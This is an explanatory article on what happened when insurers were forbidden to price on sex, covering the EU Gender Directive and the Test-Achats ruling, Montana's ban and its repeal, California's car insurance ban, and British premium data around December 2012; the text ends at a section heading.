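# What happened when insurers were forbidden from pricing on sex

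## How insurers priced on sex and what the bans forbid

Insurers in most countries have long charged men and women different prices for the same cover. Sex is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts different treatment, and several jurisdictions have forbidden insurers from pricing on it. The widest ban is the European Union's, which took effect on 21 December 2012 and covers private insurance that people buy for themselves rather than through an employer. In the United States, individual states decide. Montana banned the use of sex in all insurance pricing and later repealed its ban, and California bans it in car insurance. These bans require unisex pricing, which means a customer's sex may not change their own premium or benefit. Insurers may still use most other facts about the customer, including many that differ between men and women.

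### From rating factors to a premium

An insurer cannot know which customers will claim, but it can estimate fairly well what a large group will claim in total. It therefore sorts customers by rating factors, which are facts about the customer or the insured object, such as age or the type of car. For each combination of factors, it estimates the expected claims, then adds expenses and a margin. Car insurers commonly do this by multiplying a base price by a number for each factor. If the base price is £500 and the multipliers are 1.6 for drivers under 25 and 1.2 for a powerful engine, the premium is £960. If the insurer also applies a multiplier of 1.25 to men, a young man with that car pays £1,200 and a young woman pays £960. A like-for-like comparison, between two customers who differ only in sex, gives a gap of £240 in this example.

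*Unisex Insurance Pricing* (Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner, 2013) explains that a rating factor needs only a reasonably stable correlation with claims over time and doesn't have to cause them. Sex met that requirement and cost almost nothing to record. Customers state it on the application form and it seldom changes, whereas the driving habits, diet and working conditions that may explain the difference in claims are expensive to record and hard to check. Competition also gave insurers a reason to use sex. *'Equality' in insurance pricing* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that an insurer that measures risk better can offer lower prices to low-risk customers and stay profitable. A company that ignored sex while its rivals used it would therefore tend to keep the customers who cost more.

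Which sex paid more depended on the product. Schmeiser and colleagues took the examples below from a large insurer's 2011 prices.

| Product | Customer | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | Aged 22 | Pays £900 a year | Pays £700 a year |
| Term life insurance, £90,000 on death | Aged 40 | Pays £160 a year | Pays £110 a year |
| Pension annuity, £90,000 paid in at 55 | Income from age 65 | Receives £450 a month | Receives £400 a month |
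| Private health insurance, hospital extras | Aged 30 | Pays £70 a month | Pays £80 a month |

Young men paid more for car insurance because they have more accidents and more expensive ones; at 18 their average claims may be twice those of young women. Men also paid more for term life insurance, which pays out on death, because they die earlier. An annuity turns a sum of money into an income for life, so women, who live about five years longer on average, received less each month for the same sum. Women use more medical care for part of their lives, some of it for pregnancy and birth, so health cover cost them more at those ages. Income protection insurance, which replaces the wages of people too ill to work, also cost women more because their disability rates were higher, according to the Society of Actuaries in Ireland's *The draft EU Directive on equal insurance premiums for men* (2004).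 Under a ban, a woman therefore stood to lose on car and life insurance and to gain on annuities and health cover.

### The European ban

In November 2003 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to forbid sex-based premiums and benefits but let states delay the ban by up to six years. Insurers objected, and the text changed. Mabbett (2011), in *A Rights Revolution in Europe?*, concludes that the industry dominated this stage.

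The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), usually called the Gender Directive. Under Article 5(1), the use of sex as a factor "shall not result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits" in new contracts concluded after 21 December 2007. Article 5(2) let member states opt out by permitting "proportionate differences" where sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate, published statistics supported its use. They had to review that choice after five years but did not have to end it. Whether or not a state opted out, Article 5(3) barred insurers from charging women for the costs of pregnancy and maternity.

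By 2011 every member state was using the opt-out to let life insurers price on sex, though eight of them, including Belgium and the Netherlands, did not let car insurers do so. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats and two men, Yann van Vugt and Charles Basselier, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law that permitted sex-based pricing in life insurance. That court asked the EU's highest court whether Article 5(2) was valid.

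On 1 March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011) that Article 5(2), the directive's opt-out from unisex pricing, was invalid with effect from 21 December 2012. EU legislators may decide when to act against discrimination and may phase a rule in, but once they act, the measure must serve its own objective coherently. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had argued that men and women are not in comparable situations where their risks differ, so charging them different prices is not unequal treatment. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question. This directive's purpose was unisex pricing, and its preamble described the opt-out as an exemption from that rule, so the directive was based on the premise that men and women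 were comparable. An exemption with no end date therefore worked against the directive's aim and the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Court did not dispute the statistics linking sex to claims, and it set out no general test for which predictors an insurer may use. The German law professor Erich Schanze, in *Injustice by Generalization*, accuses the judges of taking the easy way out by deleting the exception without examining whether the general rule made sense for insurance. Lima Rego (2014), in *Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business*, welcomes the result but partly shares his complaint, arguing that the Court said too little about what makes a rating factor admissible.

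The ban applied only to new contracts. In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission defines a contract as new if either party gives the last necessary consent on or after 21 December 2012, so an offer made that November and accepted in January had to be unisex. Automatic renewals and premium adjustments under terms already agreed were exempt. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court before it ruled, had wanted the ban to cover existing contracts too, after a three-year transition. Because the Court's outcome was narrower, average prices across all policies mix unisex contracts with older ones for years, especially in life insurance and annuities, which matters when measuring the ban's effects. Italy, Luxembourg and Portugal were still adopting national legislation in December 2013.

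Insurers may also keep collecting data on sex. The European Commission says they may use it to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance, aim advertising at men or women, and interpret medical evidence. For instance, a family history of breast cancer may raise a woman's premium without raising a man's.

### Factors that correlate with sex

The directive forbids both direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Charging men and women different car insurance premiums because of their sex is direct discrimination. A surcharge on cars with powerful engines, which more men than women drive, could only be indirect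 discrimination, and an insurer can try to justify it.

The Commission's guidelines allow insurers to price on factors that correlate with sex "as long as they are true risk factors in their own right". For example, car insurers may price on engine size, but not on the driver's size or weight.

An example shows why the line is hard to draw. Suppose that half of an insurer's drivers are men, that a man costs £200 a year more in claims than a woman with the same car, and that a large engine adds £100 whoever drives it. 60% of the men and 40% of the women have large engines. When sex is banned as a rating factor, the insurer responds by omission: it deletes sex from the data and refits the model on what remains. Men make up 60% of the large-engine group and 40% of the small-engine group, so average claims in the two groups differ by £100 plus a fifth of £200, and the engine surcharge rises from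 £100 to £140. Engine size has become a proxy, a permitted variable that can carry information about the forbidden one because the two are correlated. The extra £40 is the proxy effect, the part of the surcharge that exists only because engine size stands in for sex.

Suppose the rating factor is the driver's weight instead of the engine, that weight has no influence on accidents, and that 90% of men and 10% of women are in the heavier class. After sex is omitted, the heavier drivers pay £160 more, entirely because weight is a proxy for sex. The Commission's two examples are close to these two extremes. Like the engine, most rating factors predict claims in their own right and also carry some information about sex. The guideline sorts factors into lawful and unlawful, but it doesn't limit how large a lawful factor's effect on the premium may become. An insurer also needs a model that includes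 sex to establish that a factor matters in its own right, because a low claims rate among primary-school teachers could reflect careful driving or just the number of women in the job.

Three things therefore decide how far apart the average man's and the average woman's prices remain after a ban.

- **The direct sex difference before the ban.** In the engine example it is £200. The Association of British Insurers, in ABI (2010), likewise expected a ban to have its largest effects where sex correlates most strongly with risk.
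- **Differences between men and women in other rating factors.** Here the share with large engines differs by 20 percentage points.
- **The new weight on those factors.** The surcharge is £140 where it used to be £100.

Multiplying the last two figures, a fifth and £140, gives a surviving average gap of £28, down from £220 before the ban. Engines account for £20 of this and the proxy effect for £8, which is 4% of the original £200. In the driver's-weight example, the proxy effect restores 64%. In a simple linear model, this percentage equals the share of the variation in sex that the permitted factors can explain, so it grows as insurers add factors that together predict sex. Real tariffs contain dozens of factors, and finding where a market lies between 4% and 64% requires data like those from the German car insurer discussed later.

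The like-for-like gap, by contrast, falls to zero by law. Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2018) calls the result the redistribution effect: the lower-risk sex pays more, the higher-risk sex pays less, and the overall average stays the same. This assumes that the same people keep buying. Adverse selection occurs when a price that ignores a known difference in risk shifts the mix of buyers towards people who cost more than they are charged. If the term life prices above measure cost, the unisex price for equal numbers of men and women is £135. If half the women find this too expensive and leave, the average cost of those who remain rises to about £143. Charging that drives out more women, and in the extreme case only men are left, paying £160 as before. Schmeiser and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for annuities and life insurance, which people can do without, than for car insurance,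 which drivers must hold by law.

### The fairness dispute

Kokott (2010), in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, supports the ban by comparing sex with race. She argues that no one would accept health premiums based on skin colour, even though skin cancer rates vary with it, and that sex is equally inseparable from the person and beyond their control. She also argues that life expectancy depends heavily on work, diet, smoking and social conditions, so the statistics show an association with sex but not that sex is the cause. Insurers then use sex as a "substitute criterion" for things they find harder to measure, and in her view convenience cannot justify this. Lima Rego similarly proposes that an insurer should have evidence that the statistical difference does not stem from past discrimination, and that no other factor would predict about as well with less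 harm to human rights.

Defenders of risk-based pricing hold that each group should bear its own cost. Schanze writes that a 21-year-old man in a sports car is a different risk from an older woman in a saloon, and that tariffs reflecting this difference divide the cost of accidents more justly. He recalls that German car insurers in the 1960s priced on horsepower, which was neutral between the sexes and, in his account, helped them hide cross-subsidies of every kind. Mark Hoban, then a British Treasury minister, complained that the judgment "goes against the grain of the common sense approach to equality".

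Actuarial fairness, which defenders of sex-based pricing often invoke, is the principle that customers should on average get back what they pay in, less costs. As Mabbett observes, it does not specify how large a group to average over, so a unisex tariff can meet it as well as a sex-based one. Large pools even protect people against the bad luck of belonging to an expensive group. Adverse selection is a stronger economic objection to unisex pricing, though how much it matters is an empirical question and varies by product. Kokott's argument about evidence also has a weakness, because nearly every rating factor substitutes for something the insurer cannot observe, and banning the use of sex gives insurers a reason to look for more substitutes. Her comparison with race does not depend on that argument and is a better reason to single out sex.

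The public does not fully agree with either side. In the summer of 2011, Schmeiser and colleagues surveyed 5,108 people in Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland, who rated statements defending various rating factors from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree completely). Sex averaged 3.25 in car insurance, slightly above the make of the car and slightly below age and mileage. It averaged 3.01 in term life insurance and only 2.39 in health insurance, where age and state of health scored much higher. However, the health statement justified higher prices for women by the costs of pregnancy and birth, which EU law had already excluded from premiums. The annuity score of 2.12 is hard to use because the statement said that men and women *should* receive equal payments. Agreement therefore meant rejecting sex as a factor, and the researchers do not mention reversing the scale.

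The answers reflected self-interest, with women more willing than men to accept pricing on sex in car insurance, and men more willing than women to accept it in health insurance. Nationality mattered more than sex. British men rated the practice 3.87 for car insurance, although it cost them money, while French men rated it 2.82. The wording probably favoured the insurers, because most statements included a statistical justification.

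Support weakened once respondents saw the prices in the table above and rated each gap from 1 (too high) to 4 (acceptable). Car insurance scored 2.51, almost exactly neutral, followed by health insurance at 2.44, annuities at 2.28 and term life at 2.14. The size of the gap does not explain this order, since respondents minded a car premium that was 29% higher for men less than an annuity that paid men 12.5% more.

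## Montana's ban and its repeal, and California's ban

Restrictions on sex-based insurance prices in the United States began with employers' pension schemes. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not make women contribute more than men to a pension because women live longer on average. *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) extended the rule to benefits, so employers could no longer offer women a smaller monthly pension for the same contributions. Both decisions applied a federal law on discrimination at work and did not cover policies that people bought for themselves. A life insurers' lobbyist told a committee of the Montana Legislature (1995) that companies still counted the men and women in each workforce before setting one blended rate for both sexes. The cost of a scheme therefore still depended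 on its mix of men and women.

### Prices in Montana after 1985

In 1983, Montana's legislature forbade insurers to price on sex or marital status in any line of insurance. The law took effect on 1 October 1985, 27 years before the European ban. Other states that banned pricing on sex did so only for car insurance.

Most of the evidence on the law's effects comes from an attempt to repeal it in early 1987. The state's Insurance Department had asked the companies that wrote most of Montana's life, health and car policies what they charged before and after the change. The Montana Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting* (1987), from a House committee hearing on 13 February, includes the results.

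| Policy | Change in women's average price | Change in men's average price |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance, aged 20 | +49% | −16% |
| Car insurance, married couple with a child of 16 who drives | +33% (daughter) | −8% (son) |
| Term life insurance, aged 30 | +10% | +4% |
| Whole life insurance, aged 30 | +15% | −3% |
| Individual health insurance, aged 25 | −16% | +22% |
| Individual health insurance, aged 40 | −13% | +28% |

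Women paid more for car and life insurance and less for health insurance, and men's prices mostly moved the other way. The car figures overstate the law's effect on young women's premiums because they include a general rise that the department estimated at 12%. Excluding that rise, 20-year-old women paid about a third more and 20-year-old men about a quarter less.

Few drivers belonged to the groups that lost under the ban. The Women's Lobbyist Fund, a coalition that defended the law, gave the committee state statistics showing that single women under 25 made up 5.9% of drivers and married people under 25 another 3.5%. Most insurers in the department's survey had already charged 40-year-old men and women the same.

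A unisex price should fall between the two prices it replaces, at a point that depends on how many men and women buy. Some insurers' prices did, including State Farm Mutual's. It had charged a 20-year-old man $614 and a 20-year-old woman $331 for the same car, and afterwards it charged both $480. All Nation had charged $128 and $90, and afterwards charged both $154, about a fifth more than the man's old price. Its price for 40-year-olds also rose by about a fifth, so in effect it had moved young women onto the men's tariff. Life insurers often did the same. Of the 12 in the survey that still sold annually renewable term cover, six charged 50-year-old women the same price they had previously charged men. Lincoln National, one of the six, raised a woman's premium from $199.50 to $320.

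A life insurer that cannot predict who will buy is safest charging everyone the men's price, and Montana's small market gave companies little reason to work out a better one. According to Insurance Journal, agents testified during a later repeal attempt in 2009 that some insurers would not draw up separate rates for so small a state, so they charged everyone more.

Supporters of the ban suspected that insurers were retaliating. At a Senate hearing on 19 March 1987, also recorded in the Montana Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting* (1987), the state coordinator of the National Organization for Women (NOW) called the new rates the insurers' revenge. An official from the insurance commissioner's office told the senators that one half-time employee reviewed car insurance rates and that the office could not examine every increase. State Farm's representative replied that the company's rate changes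 had raised its overall income in Montana by only 3%. The company-by-company prices cannot settle the argument, because an insurer could have chosen the men's tariff either to punish the state or to avoid a loss.

Insurers also withdrew products. The department counted about 37% fewer life insurance products than before the law. Washington National cut its range from 47 to 5, which accounted for more than half of the net fall among the insurers listed. Aetna stopped selling individual health policies in Montana but continued in the other 49 states. A health insurance agent testified that many companies had stopped offering disability income insurance, and that others now required a six-month waiting period or a minimum income.

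Buyers could also leave the Montana market. One agent quoted a life policy for a 45-year-old woman that cost $1,919 in Wyoming and $2,651 in Montana. Agents picked such cases to support repeal, so they don't show how common the difference was. But a ban in one small state does let insurers and buyers go elsewhere, which a ban across the European Union mostly prevents.

The Women's Lobbyist Fund had commissioned its own study from an economics graduate student at the University of Montana, who used Wyoming, which had no ban, to allow for inflation and other general changes. Like the department, the study found that women paid less for health insurance after the ban, 24% less for single women aged 30. But it found that single men paid 4% less at 30 and 8% more at 45, while the department found increases of 22% at 25 and 28% at 40. Each set of averages came from only five or six insurers, so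 a different mix of companies could explain much of the difference. Pooling men and women cannot by itself lower prices for both, so something other than the law must also have lowered the prices in the Fund's study for 30-year-olds.

The Fund added up what the old prices had cost women over a lifetime. A woman paid $1,443 less than a man for car insurance between 16 and 25 and was $745 better off on whole life insurance. But she paid $5,256 more for health insurance and $7,100 more for disability cover, and received $6,720 less from an annuity. The net cost to her was $16,888. That total applies to a woman who bought all five policies herself. A woman who had health cover through an employer and no private disability policy or annuity would have been $2,188 better off than a man under the old system, an advantage the ban removed.

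Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz recall in *Litigating Sex-Based Discrimination in Insurance* that, before the law took effect, NOW expected the ban to save a woman $8,000 over her lifetime, while the industry expected it to cost her $16,000. The choice of policies may also explain this much wider disagreement.

### Separating sex from marital status and mileage

Neither Montana survey could isolate the effect on car insurance of ending pricing by sex, because the law ended pricing by marital status on the same day. Young married couples lost a discount, and State Farm told the House committee that its average premium had risen by $127 a year for them and by $122 for cars with young single women drivers.

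A study of Michigan's earlier ban had the same problem. Hunstad (1995), in *Measuring and Modifying the Effect of Auto Rating Factors*, reports Wallace's 1984 estimates that premiums rose by at most 21% for single women under 25, fell by at most 15% for single men under 25, and rose by about 4% for adults generally. Wallace could not separate the effect of removing sex from the effects of removing marital status, new surcharges for bad driving records, changes to the age factors, or inflation. The Michigan act also restricted pricing by territory, according to the Mackinac Center, a policy institute in the state.

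Hunstad, an analyst at the California Department of Insurance, had tried to hold the other factors constant. Using the customers of one large California insurer, he estimated what would happen if it dropped sex, marital status and age together but kept the number of years a driver had held a licence. Single men under 25 would pay 9% less and single women under 25 3% less, while young married drivers of both sexes would pay 11% more. Single women would lose the advantage of their sex but presumably gain more from sharing a price with married drivers, who claim less. The estimate suggests that if only sex had been banned as a pricing factor, young women's premiums would have risen by more than they did under a ban on both sex and marital status. It also suggests that part of what Montana's critics blamed on unisex pricing came from the rule on marital status.

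NOW argued that women drove about half as many miles as men and had roughly the same number of accidents per mile. If so, sex had been a rough substitute for distance driven, and insurers could have measured distance properly instead. One of the three car insurers that answered NOW's price survey had begun to charge different prices above and below 15 miles a day, but only for cars with a driver under 25, the age group in which sex had mattered most. The Fund's representative was therefore not quite right to tell the committee that Montana's insurers had introduced no new rating factors when the old ones were removed.

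### The repeal of 2021

Opponents of the ban kept trying to get it repealed. Governor Ted Schwinden vetoed one repeal bill in the late 1980s, arguing that Montana's constitution forbids sex discrimination, and the 2009 attempt also failed. In April 2021 a new governor signed House Bill 379, which let insurers use sex and marital status again from 1 January 2022. NAIFA, a trade association for insurance agents and financial advisers, helped the state's insurance commissioner write and promote the bill.

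That commissioner, Troy Downing, said in the Montana State Auditor's *House Bill 379* (2021) that the ban had "artificially inflated insurance premiums for women, particularly in life and auto insurance". Six days earlier, the Consumer Federation of America, a national consumer group, had predicted in *Newly Signed Montana Law Will Raise Auto Insurance Rates for Women* (2021) that the repeal would raise women's auto premiums.

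Much of this conflict arises because the claims cover different age groups and products. Downing's claim fits life insurance and also car insurance for women under about 25, for whom the 1987 survey found large increases. The Consumer Federation's figures are for car insurance at age 35. At that age, women paid an average of $488 a year in Idaho against $478 for men, $429 against $415 in South Dakota, and $603 against $551 in North Dakota. A 20-year-old woman in Montana could therefore expect the repeal to lower her car insurance premium, while a 35-year-old woman could expect to pay slightly more.

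Neither statement mentioned annuities or disability income insurance, where the repeal again exposed women to worse terms. Women had gained most clearly in health insurance in 1985, but those gains no longer depend on Montana's law because federal law now forbids sex-based health premiums.

The remaining disagreement concerns women over 25, for whom the answer depends on the company. Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz, who represented opponents of the repeal in court, describe a 2022 Consumer Federation test of four insurers with about 40% of Montana's car insurance market. Farmers and Progressive charged women between 8% and 17% more than men, Liberty Mutual charged men 22% more, and GEICO did not yet charge men and women differently. The lawyers present the Farmers and Progressive gaps as increases for women, but the same gaps could arise if the insurers cut men's prices and left women's unchanged.

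No sound evaluation of the repeal exists. A useful one would compare insurers' filed rates in Montana before and after January 2022 with their rates in a neighbouring state. The Montana State Auditor's *State Auditor James Brown successfully defends the constitutionality of HB 379* (2026) says the repeal lowered rates "for some Montanans" but gives no figures.

That statement, dated 9 March 2026, announced the end of a lawsuit by consumers and women's organisations. Judge Mike Menahan had heard the case on 5 February. His *Order* (2026) quotes the title of House Bill 379, which calls sex-based actuarial tables "a Nondiscriminatory Approach to Setting Insurance Premium Rates". By the time he ruled, the argument was mainly about marital status. In 2015 the Consumer Federation had found that several large insurers raised a woman's car premium by an average of 20% after her husband died.

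Sellers (2026) reports in *Married drivers can get a discount says Montana* that the judge reasoned that Montana's constitution gives heightened protection against discrimination by race, sex and religion, but not by marital status. The state therefore only had to show a legitimate interest in letting insurers use marital status, and the judge accepted a competitive market with premiums matched to risk as sufficient. A court that reviewed sex-based premiums under the heightened standard would require a stronger justification, so the ruling leaves the repeal of the ban on sex-based pricing less secure than the commissioner's announcement suggests.

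### California's ban in car insurance

The Consumer Federation's warning about older women drew on tests it had published in 2017. Stateline, a news service that covers state policy, reported that among 40- and 60-year-olds with perfect driving records, insurers charged women more than equivalent men nearly twice as often as the reverse. Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz put the average difference between men and women aged 40 to 60 at about $100 a year. In Texas, another consumer organisation found that women paid an average of $56 a year more than men for the legal minimum cover.

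In Montana just before its ban, by contrast, none of the 23 car insurers in the 1987 survey had charged a 40-year-old woman more than a man, and seven had charged her less. The researchers in 2017 had prices but no claims records, so they could not tell whether middle-aged women had become more expensive to insure. Several large insurers declined to explain their pricing to Stateline. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, GEICO almost always treated women as the higher risk and State Farm almost never did. A difference that reverses from one company to the next is weak evidence that sex itself predicts accidents at that age, although two insurers can legitimately reach opposite results if they attract different customers.

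As one of his last acts in office, California's insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, banned the use of sex in pricing private car insurance from 1 January 2019. He based the ban partly on insurers' inconsistency, since an internal analysis had found that some of the state's insurers charged women more than similar men and others charged them less. He also argued that prices should reflect what drivers can control. Insurers had until 30 June to submit new rating plans.

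Few people expected California's ban to have large effects. Since 1988 a ballot measure, Proposition 103, had required the state's insurers to base car premiums mainly on driving record, mileage and experience, so sex had less influence on premiums. A spokeswoman for the industry's Insurance Information Institute predicted that premiums would rise or fall by about $25 a year.

California's ban has no sound evaluation either. The closest is a preliminary draft by an economist at the University of Warwick. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022) uses a national survey of household spending to track what people paid for car insurance between 2010 and 2020. Before the ban, men under 25 in California paid about 15% more than women of the same age. After it, young men's premiums fell and young women's rose, which narrowed the gap. The draft inconsistently reports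 the reduction relative to the gap among older Californians, giving six percentage points in one place and eight in another. The reduction is four points when compared with young drivers in states that still allowed pricing on sex.

On any of these figures, about half the gap or more remained. A gap could remain even if insurers obeyed the law, because the survey records what young men and women spent, and they drive different cars and buy different amounts of cover. Demirci also counts all of 2019 as "after", although insurers were still submitting new rating plans in the first half of the year, so some of those premiums were set under the old plans.

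More importantly, the draft examines how insurers changed their other rating factors. American car insurers must file their pricing rules with state regulators, including the weight they give to each factor, so Demirci could see these weights. She first used a national travel survey to find which characteristics best predict that a driver is a man under 25, and these included driving a pickup or certain other models. She then compared the weights on these cars with the weights on models that young men are no more likely to drive than anyone else. Insurers rated the young men's cars about 7% riskier than the comparison models before the ban and about 14% riskier afterwards. In the spending data, pickup owners' premiums rose by 9% after the ban, while premiums for owners of the comparison models did not change significantly.

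Omitting sex from pricing should produce this pattern, even if nobody at the insurer intends it. A 50-year-old woman with a pickup then pays part of the surcharge that young men used to pay.

The evidence falls short of proof, though, because Demirci does not describe a matching comparison of car models in states that kept sex as a rating factor. If pickups became more expensive to repair, or their drivers had more serious accidents, their weights would have risen in California without any ban. The draft also does not calculate how much of the old difference between men and women the increase would have restored if all of it were a proxy effect.

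## What men and women paid in Europe before and after December 2012

The European ban affected young drivers most. In early 2011, average British quotes for comprehensive car insurance were £2,976 for men aged 17 to 20 and £1,694 for women of that age, according to the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011). Across all ages, the averages were much closer, at £728 for men and £655 for women. The figures came from Confused.com, a price comparison website that publishes a quarterly index with the consultancy Towers Watson (now WTW). The index averages the five best quotes on the site, so it measures what insurers offer people who shop around.

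### The forecasts

Duncan Anderson, a motor insurance actuary quoted by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, averaged the prices for young men and young women and predicted that women aged 17 to 20 might pay about 40% more. His calculation assumed that both groups would end up with the same average price. The ban does not require that, because insurers can still price on the car and other factors, which may differ between young men and women.

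For Oxera's *The use of gender in insurance pricing* (2010), commissioned by the Association of British Insurers, actuarial consultants used 2008 data from several large British insurers to compare prices with and without sex as a rating factor. Without it, prices were almost 25% higher for women under 25 and 10% lower for men under 25. In December 2011 Oxera reported on a study for the German insurers' association that used data from seven EU countries. It predicted that prices would rise by at least 11% for 20-year-old women buying car insurance and by around 30% or more for 40-year-old women buying life insurance.

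The British government opposed the ruling and largely accepted the industry's view. HM Treasury's *UK response to the 1 March European Court of Justice ruling* (2012) forecast rises of up to 25% for young women's car insurance and 10–15% for women's term life insurance. The Treasury had also estimated that women drivers would pay over £900 million more a year in total, according to Out-Law News' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*.

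### Quotes from early and late December 2012

In 2013 Oxera checked its forecasts against real quotes for car insurance in Germany, Italy and the UK, and for term life insurance and annuities. It collected the quotes from comparison websites in early December 2012 and again in late December, focusing on the three most competitive. It used the same customer profile both times, so a change in price could not come from a change in the customer's details.

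Most of the new unisex prices fell between the old price for men and the old price for women. Young women paid more for car insurance in all three countries. In Italy all prices rose, while in Britain young men's prices fell by more than young women's rose. Every product remained available to men and women of all ages. Oxera had expected this, since sex is rarely the most important rating factor.

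The study covered only one customer profile and a few weeks, when insurers were still finding out what their rivals would charge. According to British Insurance Brokers' Association figures reported in loveMONEY's *Car insurance quotes fall for women as providers lose money* (2013), car insurance prices immediately rose about 14% for women and fell about 8% for men. Demand then dropped, and some insurers lowered their prices again between December and January.

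Term life prices settled much closer to men's old price than to women's, so men saved little and women paid a lot more. In Britain, the new price for £200,000 of cover was slightly higher than men's old price. Oxera attributes the general pattern to more of the customers being men.

That explanation does not fit Britain well. Insurers that answered the HM Treasury consultation estimated that men and women each made up half of term life customers at companies that sold no joint policies, and that the split was 40% men, 32% women and 28% joint at companies that did. Pooling customers in these proportions should produce a price near the midpoint between the men's and women's prices. In 2011 a 30-year-old non-smoking man paid around £8 a month for £150,000 of cover and a woman paid £6 to £7. Dave Grimshaw, a life insurance actuary quoted by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, expected a unisex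 price of £7 to £7.50.

Men may buy larger policies, which would bring the pooled price closer to theirs, but pooling the same customers cannot raise it above what men alone used to pay. Something else must also have raised British prices. Oxera suggests that other costs changed, for example because of long-term interest rates. Respondents to the Treasury had warned that tax changes and new capital rules would take effect at about the same time, making the ruling's effect hard to isolate. Insurers may also have added a margin because they could not predict who would buy, as some of Montana's life insurers probably did when they moved women onto men's prices.

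Oxera collected data on prices but not sales, so its finding that term life insurance remained available doesn't show that women kept buying it. In 2011 Oxera had worried most about Spain, Poland and the Czech Republic. Middle-aged men's death rates exceed women's by more in those countries than in Germany or the Netherlands, so a unisex price would be an especially bad deal for women there.

### Why the British car insurance figures disagree

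A month after the ban, the comparison site Uswitch reported in *One month on from EU gender ruling* (2013) that average quotes for women aged 17 and 18 had risen by 50%, from £1,307 to £1,965, while those for men of that age had fallen by 5%. Across all ages, average quotes had risen by 8% for women and fallen by 6% for men.

A year later, the ban seemed to have had almost no effect on women's premiums. The comparison site GoCompare analysed 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013 and found that premiums had fallen by £146 overall and by £59 for women. Only women aged 17 to 20 saw their average premium rise, by £9. *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?* (Gil-Bazo, 2016) cites these figures to dispute a claim by Michael Gove, then Britain's justice secretary, that the Court had raised women's premiums.

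The Confused.com index covers young drivers over the whole period, so it shows how both could be right. The prices below come from four reports on the index: Insurance Age's *Average car insurance price difference between sexes just £27* (2013), Canadian Underwriter's *Gender neutral pricing in EU results in 32% increase in premiums* (2013), Actuarial Post's *Young female drivers hardest hit by EU Gender Directive* (2013) and *UK car insurance premiums drop 12.5%*. The averages for all drivers come partly from the trade magazine Insurance Times, in *Average cost of car insurance is now £678* (2013), and *But female motorists see premiums rise as Gender Directive takes effect* (2013). "About" marks a price calculated from a reported percentage change.

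| Quarter | Women aged 17–20 | Men aged 17–20 | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2012 | £1,878 | £3,596 | £797 |
| July–September 2012 | about £1,710 | about £3,310 | £757 |
| October–December 2012 | about £1,990 | about £2,960 | about £736 |
| January–March 2013 | £2,256 | £2,848 | £736 |
| April–June 2013 | £1,995 | £2,493 | £678 |
| October–December 2013 | about £1,750 | about £2,250 | £644 |

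Young women's prices rose steeply and then fell back, so the measured change depends on the dates compared. Prices rose by 32% in the six months to early 2013 and by 6% in the year to the second quarter of 2013, but fell by 12% between the last quarter of 2012 and the last quarter of 2013. Uswitch compared quotes from before 13 December with quotes from 21 December onwards, so its comparison included the steep rise. GoCompare's period began before the ban and ended after most of that rise had reversed. In the table, young women's average price at the end of 2013 is about £40 above its level in July–September 2012 but about £240 below its level in October–December 2012. GoCompare's rise of £9 is between these two changes.

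The starting price was also unusually low. The Independent's *Car insurance costs fall ahead of gender equality* reported that premiums for women under 20 were 17.3% lower in November 2012 than a year before. Gareth Kloet of Confused.com said insurers had been targeting young drivers in the hope that they would renew with the same company the next year. A woman who bought during this price war could expect an increase even without a ban.

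Meanwhile, car insurance was getting cheaper for nearly everyone. Analysts quoted by the Law Gazette attributed this partly to optimism about reforms to whiplash claims, the neck-injury claims that British insurers blamed for high premiums. A young woman whose premium stayed the same during 2013 was therefore paying more relative to other drivers. If young women's prices had followed the average for all drivers from the third quarter of 2012, they would have fallen to about £1,450 by the end of 2013. They were about 20% higher than that, or 15% higher if the comparison starts in the second quarter, before young women's discounts grew. By the same calculation, young men's prices were 20–23% lower than if they had followed the average.

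This estimate is rough because young drivers' prices may not follow the market, but it is a better guide to the ban's effect than either the 50% or the £9. It is about half of Anderson's forecast for the same age group and somewhat below the 25% in Oxera's report, which should, if anything, have been lower because it covered women up to 25. The industry had an interest in high forecasts, and these two were probably too high, though not absurd.

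A comparison site's average quote can also change because different people use the site, even if no insurer changes a price. Young women who expected a large increase could have bought insurance early or put off buying a car. Uswitch had at least 20,000 quotes, but it divided them among ten age groups and two sexes, which left few in some groups, and the later quotes came from a period that included Christmas. Uswitch also reported that the gap between men and women narrowed from 14% to 2%, but by its own averages, men's quotes were 35% higher than women's before the ban (£658 against £488) and 17% higher after it (£619 against £529).

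The AA, a British motoring organisation that also sells insurance, found a smaller increase. Premiums for women aged 17 to 22 rose by 4.7% in the last quarter of 2012, while the average for all drivers fell by 2.9% (Stinson, 2013, *Car insurance costs down but younger women pay more*). The ban was in force for only the last eleven days of that quarter.

Some insurers had probably begun to change their prices before the deadline. In the Confused.com index, young women's average for the last quarter of 2012 was about 16% above the previous quarter's. A jump confined to the last eleven days would have had to be enormous to raise the average that much. However, Claims Journal (2012) reported in October that the gap between men's and women's quotes on another comparison site, MoneySupermarket, had not narrowed. If insurers did move early, the quotes Oxera collected in early December already included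 part of the change, so its comparison understates the full effect.

### Whether the average premium rose

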